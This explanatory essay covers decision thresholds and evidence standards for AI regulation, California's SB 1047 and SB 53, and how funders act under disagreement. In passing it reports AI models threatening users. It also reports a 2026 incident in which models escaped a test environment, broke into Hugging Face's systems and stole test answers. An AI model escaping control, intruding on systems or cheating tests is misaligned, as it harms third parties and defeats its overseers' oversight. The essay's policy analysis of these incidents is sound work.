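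Safety researchers face the same choice when they sort transcripts. If a model clearly makes a threat in 8 of 20 runs and does something ambiguous in 4 more, its threat rate is 40% or 60%, depending on whether the ambiguous runs count. The adviser can ask for both figures. Douglas thinks the consequences of an error can affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but that wanting a claim to be true is no reason to believe it.

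### The decision threshold

The adviser can calculate how likely a danger must be before a rule is worth passing. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, F the cost of a false alarm (passing the rule when there is no danger) and M the cost of a miss (failing to pass it when there is). On average:

cost of acting = (1 − p) × F

cost of not acting = p × M

Acting costs less when (1 − p) × F is smaller than p × M, which is the same as:

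p > F ÷ (F + M)

The decision threshold is how probable the danger must be for a rule to be worth adopting. Suppose a bill would make developers report every case in which a model breaks out of a test environment. The rule would cost $1 million a year whether or not the danger is real, and would prevent $10 million of harm a year if it is. A false alarm, adopting the rule when the danger isn't real, therefore costs $1 million a year. A miss, not adopting it when the danger is real, costs $9 million a year, which is the $10 million of harm minus the $1 million saved. The threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs, or 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10%.

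After reading about an experiment, the adviser thought the danger was 75% likely and his more sceptical colleague thought it was 25% likely. Both should vote for this rule. Even on the colleague's figure, acting costs $0.75 million on average and not acting costs $2.25 million. They may still disagree about other rules, as these invented figures illustrate:

| Measure | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Threshold |
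|---|---|---|---|
| Report incidents | $1 million | $9 million | 10% |
| Pay for outside tests before release | $4 million | $16 million | 20% |
| Ban release for a year | $60 million | $40 million | 60% |

Only the adviser should support the ban. A committee that asks whether the evidence is good enough to regulate AI is therefore asking several questions at once, and their answers may differ.

The harm from a wrong decision is often as disputed as the probability, but the adviser doesn't need exact figures. At a probability of 25%, a rule is worth passing unless a false alarm would do more than a third as much harm as a miss. In estimating the harm of a miss, he must count only the harm this rule would prevent, which may be small if nobody enforces it.

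The formula is least helpful when somebody claims that a miss would be almost infinitely bad. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about one in a million, and nobody can estimate probabilities that small. Drastic measures can also cause disasters, which count toward the harm of a false alarm.

### The argument over evidence-based policy

Governments have the same problem on a larger scale, which Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

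In a 2024 statement hosted by Stanford RegLab, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They argued that a major law based on a poor understanding of the danger may do more harm than good. They also asked for more research, more transparency from developers and better monitoring of harm.

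*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of evidence favours inaction because the available evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers also advise companies not to write dangers down, because an opponent could use the documents in court.

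A good safety record can also mislead. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle Challenger, which made nine successful flights before it exploded on the tenth. Even if every flight had a one in ten chance of disaster, nine in a row would succeed 39% of the time, so the nine successes were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe.

Casper and colleagues' main proposal depends on the distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with an AI system, and process rules, which limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that a poor understanding of the risks can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. They think the same poor understanding is a reason to pass process rules now, because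 those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registering advanced models with the government, reporting incidents, documenting how to shut a model down, and protecting whistleblowers.

Martin Casado, the venture capitalist who had told a US Senate forum that AI was no longer a black box, argues that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of earlier computer systems (Casado, 2024, *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*). He cites false alarms such as OpenAI's GPT-2, which once seemed too dangerous to release. Companies have since released far more powerful models with, in his view, minimal effects on security threats. He also worries that large companies will capture the regulators and that overreach will harm the American economy.

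In an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, a writer who is very worried about AI makes a different case for strict standards. Science, like a court, excludes some evidence that would persuade a perfectly rational person, which makes it slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, perhaps 80 years before scientists reached a consensus. But strict standards also protect the public from people with bad judgment. The writer suggests that if policymakers relaxed them, vaccine bans would be more likely than well-designed AI rules. The writer also sees a serious chance that the same standards will get people killed in the case of AI, and hopes scientists can reach a consensus faster this time.

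### Where they really differ

The two groups of researchers agree more than their papers' titles suggest. The 2024 statement calls for strong evidence only for policies that commit a government to a great deal, and a duty to report incidents commits it to very little. Bommasani has since said in a Stanford HAI interview, *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), that people have used the demand for evidence to obstruct regulation, which is one of Casper and colleagues' main complaints. The two groups still disagree mostly about whether the law should force companies to disclose information, which the 2024 statement left vague.

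Casado has a deeper disagreement with Casper and colleagues. He is right that a legislator should count only the harm AI adds, since a rule on AI cannot prevent harm that would happen without AI. But developers hold much of the information needed to measure that added harm. If they don't have to share it, Casado's condition may never be met, however large the risk is. He does not explain how governments would get this information.

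The two sides also disagree widely about how much harm a false alarm would do. Casper and colleagues call the cost of registering a few models unnecessarily "practically negligible". That is plausible for registration but less so for their list as a whole. An outside risk assessment can take weeks and requires access to a company's secrets. Rules are also often hard to repeal. Casado assumes that even modest rules can do lasting damage. Both positions would be stronger with estimates of what compliance costs.

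Used honestly, the threshold formula doesn't favour a vaccine ban, because a mistaken ban would lead to many deaths. But a politician who distrusts vaccines will enter a high probability that they cause harm and a low estimate of the harm a ban would do. A legislature can limit this abuse by demanding less evidence only for measures that impose little burden and are easy to reverse. It could also end each new rule after three years unless legislators renew it, which would reduce the harm from a false alarm.

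### What California tried

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made leading developers assess whether their models could cause mass deaths, hire outside auditors every year and keep a way to shut the models down. Newsom said that rules should rest on empirical evidence, and asked three academics to lead a study.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) neither supported nor opposed any particular bill. They counted models, simulations and the history of other industries as evidence, along with harm that has already happened, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would be destructive. Like Casado, they told policymakers to focus on marginal risk, but they drew a different conclusion from the inconclusive evidence. They wanted the state to generate more evidence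 by requiring transparency, protecting whistleblowers and outside testers, and collecting reports of harm.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, expanded a new bill to draw on these recommendations, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom approved the bill within months of the recommendations, on 29 September 2025, as *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025).

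SB 53 requires large developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A California Assembly analysis notes that the law sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and regularly send it their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The law left out SB 1047's annual audits and shutdown requirement. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

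In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then broken into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test. A state official told a hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The public learned about it because the two companies chose to disclose it.

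Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain the gap. All three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. Three categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the incident also demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". A company may be unable to tell whether an incident meets this condition without an investigation, and reports are meant to provide the information for that investigation. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of anything likely to change people's understanding of the risks, such as an unexpected ability or a failed safeguard.

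The agency that receives the reports replied that the law isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. It is right that a flood of trivial reports would take time to read, but that burden can be weighed against the benefit. If only one report in 50 contained a serious warning, the rule would still be worthwhile as long as missing a warning did more than 49 times as much harm as handling a needless report. A needless report might take a few days of staff time, so this condition is easy to meet. California set its threshold far too high for a measure that requires so little work.

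Wiener and some AI safety experts now say the 2024 veto of SB 1047 was a mistake. Wiener believes the bill would have covered the OpenAI incident, but he wrote it and was running for Congress when he said so. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing the bill, and Khanna still prefers federal rules. The incident weakens the argument Lofgren and other members of Congress made in 2024 that the risks the bill addressed were hypothetical. It can't alone show that the veto was unreasonable, since a sensible decision can turn out badly.

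OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but called for a stronger SB 53 after the incident. This may mean that compliance is affordable, or that a large company can bear costs that would hurt its smaller rivals, as Casado fears.

On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (CalMatters, 2026) describes this as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), two other new laws deal with auditors: SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 will require anyone who audits AI systems to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit.

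The agencies' recommendations came out in November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists state safety standards, mandatory independent testing, wider incident reporting, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI systems in designing their own successors. None of this is law yet. The proposals also differ greatly in how much harm a false alarm would do. Reporting more incidents takes little effort, whereas shutting down a model that millions of people use could be very disruptive. Legislators should therefore ask for much stronger evidence for using the shutdown power than for widening the reporting rule.

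*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) calls SB 53 a critical first step that will inform later policies, and urges California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both this assessment and the California report, and several other people worked on both, so the assessment's favourable view of the law is not independent of the advice behind it.

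The adviser could improve on SB 53 by adding a conditional restriction to his bill. Both scientists would say in advance which findings would justify restricting a model's release, and the bill would impose the restriction only if two independent groups reported those findings. A legislator who doubts the danger can support such a clause because it would impose little burden if the findings never appeared.

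### What another test is worth

Funders can also pay for more evidence before they decide. They can calculate the value of information, which is how much running a test first is expected to improve the decision.

Suppose a funder could spend $8 million on a research programme whose results would be worth $25 million if its central claim is true and nothing if it is false. The same money spent on a safer project would certainly produce results worth $10 million. She thinks the claim is 50% likely to be true, so the programme is worth 0.5 × $25 million, or $12.5 million, on average. If she had to decide today, she should fund the programme.

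Now suppose that she can first pay for a replication that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. Half the time it will support the claim and raise her confidence to 80%. The programme is then worth $20 million on average, and she funds it. The other half of the time it will lower her confidence to 20%. The programme is then worth only $5 million, so she chooses the safer project. Her expected result is:

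(0.5 × $20 million) + (0.5 × $10 million) = $15 million

The replication raises the expected value of her decision by $2.5 million, so that is the most she should pay for it, including the cost of any delay. If it costs $500,000 and waiting costs another $300,000, she still gains $1.7 million on average. Even a perfect test would be worth only $5 million.

A test has no value if she would make the same choice whatever it found. The programme is better than the safer project whenever the claim is more than 40% likely. A replication that was right only 60% of the time could lower her confidence from 50% to exactly 40%, where the two projects are equally good, so it would be worth nothing to her. Her starting belief matters as well:

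| Belief before the replication | Best expected value without it | With an 80% accurate replication | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $10 million | $10.8 million | $0.8 million |
| 50% | $12.5 million | $15 million | $2.5 million |
| 80% | $20 million | $20 million | None |

In the last row, a bad result would cut her confidence from 80% to 50%, but she would still fund the programme.

The same reasoning supports cheap reporting rules. Incident reports can help a legislature even if they reveal no danger, because it may decide against an expensive ban after seeing them. This benefit should also be counted, since it reduces the net loss from a false alarm.

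### How funders act under disagreement

Many funders, including the AI Security Institute and Schmidt Sciences, release money in stages. This would solve the grant-maker's deadline problem, because a first payment can keep a team together while somebody runs the decisive test.

Some evidence suggests that small early grants work well. Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) compared companies that narrowly won grants from the US Department of Energy with companies that narrowly missed them. A first grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later attracting venture capital, apparently because the company could build a prototype and find out whether its technology worked. Later grants of about $1 million had much weaker effects.

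But frequent checks can discourage ambitious research. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay and his colleagues studied biologists with long-term funding from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failures. These biologists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than similar scientists with government grants, which have shorter review cycles. Azoulay and his colleagues matched the two groups statistically because the institute picks unusually promising people, but that selection may still explain some of the difference. The grant-maker could set one demanding check early, then leave the team alone for two years.

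Funders sometimes pay for replications. The largest such effort in cancer biology, funded by the Arnold Foundation, set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers. After eight years, the team had finished 50 experiments from 23 papers, and the effects it found were typically 85% smaller than the original ones. It finished so few partly because the original papers left out important details, so anyone paying for a replication should first check that the code, data and instructions are available. AI experiments are usually faster to repeat, since researchers can often rerun them on an open model in days.

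Another approach is to fund both sides. Coefficient Giving has long divided its money among causes that make sense under different assumptions, which it calls worldview diversification. In the grant-maker's example, if half the money achieved half of each project's value, an even split would be worth $11.25 million on average, less than the programme alone. Splitting makes sense if the first dollars in each project do the most good. If half the money achieved two-thirds of each project's value, the split would be worth $15 million. Funders should therefore ask each team what it would do with half its budget.

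The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose largest donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, uses disagreement among its advisers. Each adviser estimates how much good the first dollars given to an applicant would do, and how quickly the benefit of further dollars would fall. The advisers discuss the applications and can revise their estimates. Software then simulates what each adviser would fund with a share of the budget, and the donors decide how much weight each adviser gets.

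This process deliberately favours projects that at least one adviser finds exciting over projects that everyone finds acceptable. Suppose one adviser gives a proposal 10 out of 10 and another gives it 2, while both give a second proposal 7. A panel that averages scores would choose the second. The fund's process could support the first, which makes sense if the enthusiastic adviser knows something the other does not.

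The enthusiast may also be wrong. If each of ten advisers has a 5% chance of greatly overrating a useless project, and their mistakes are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them will. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of this process's results with an ordinary panel's. The grant-maker could limit the danger by giving an adviser's favourite project a small first grant and asking the adviser beforehand what result would make them stop recommending it.
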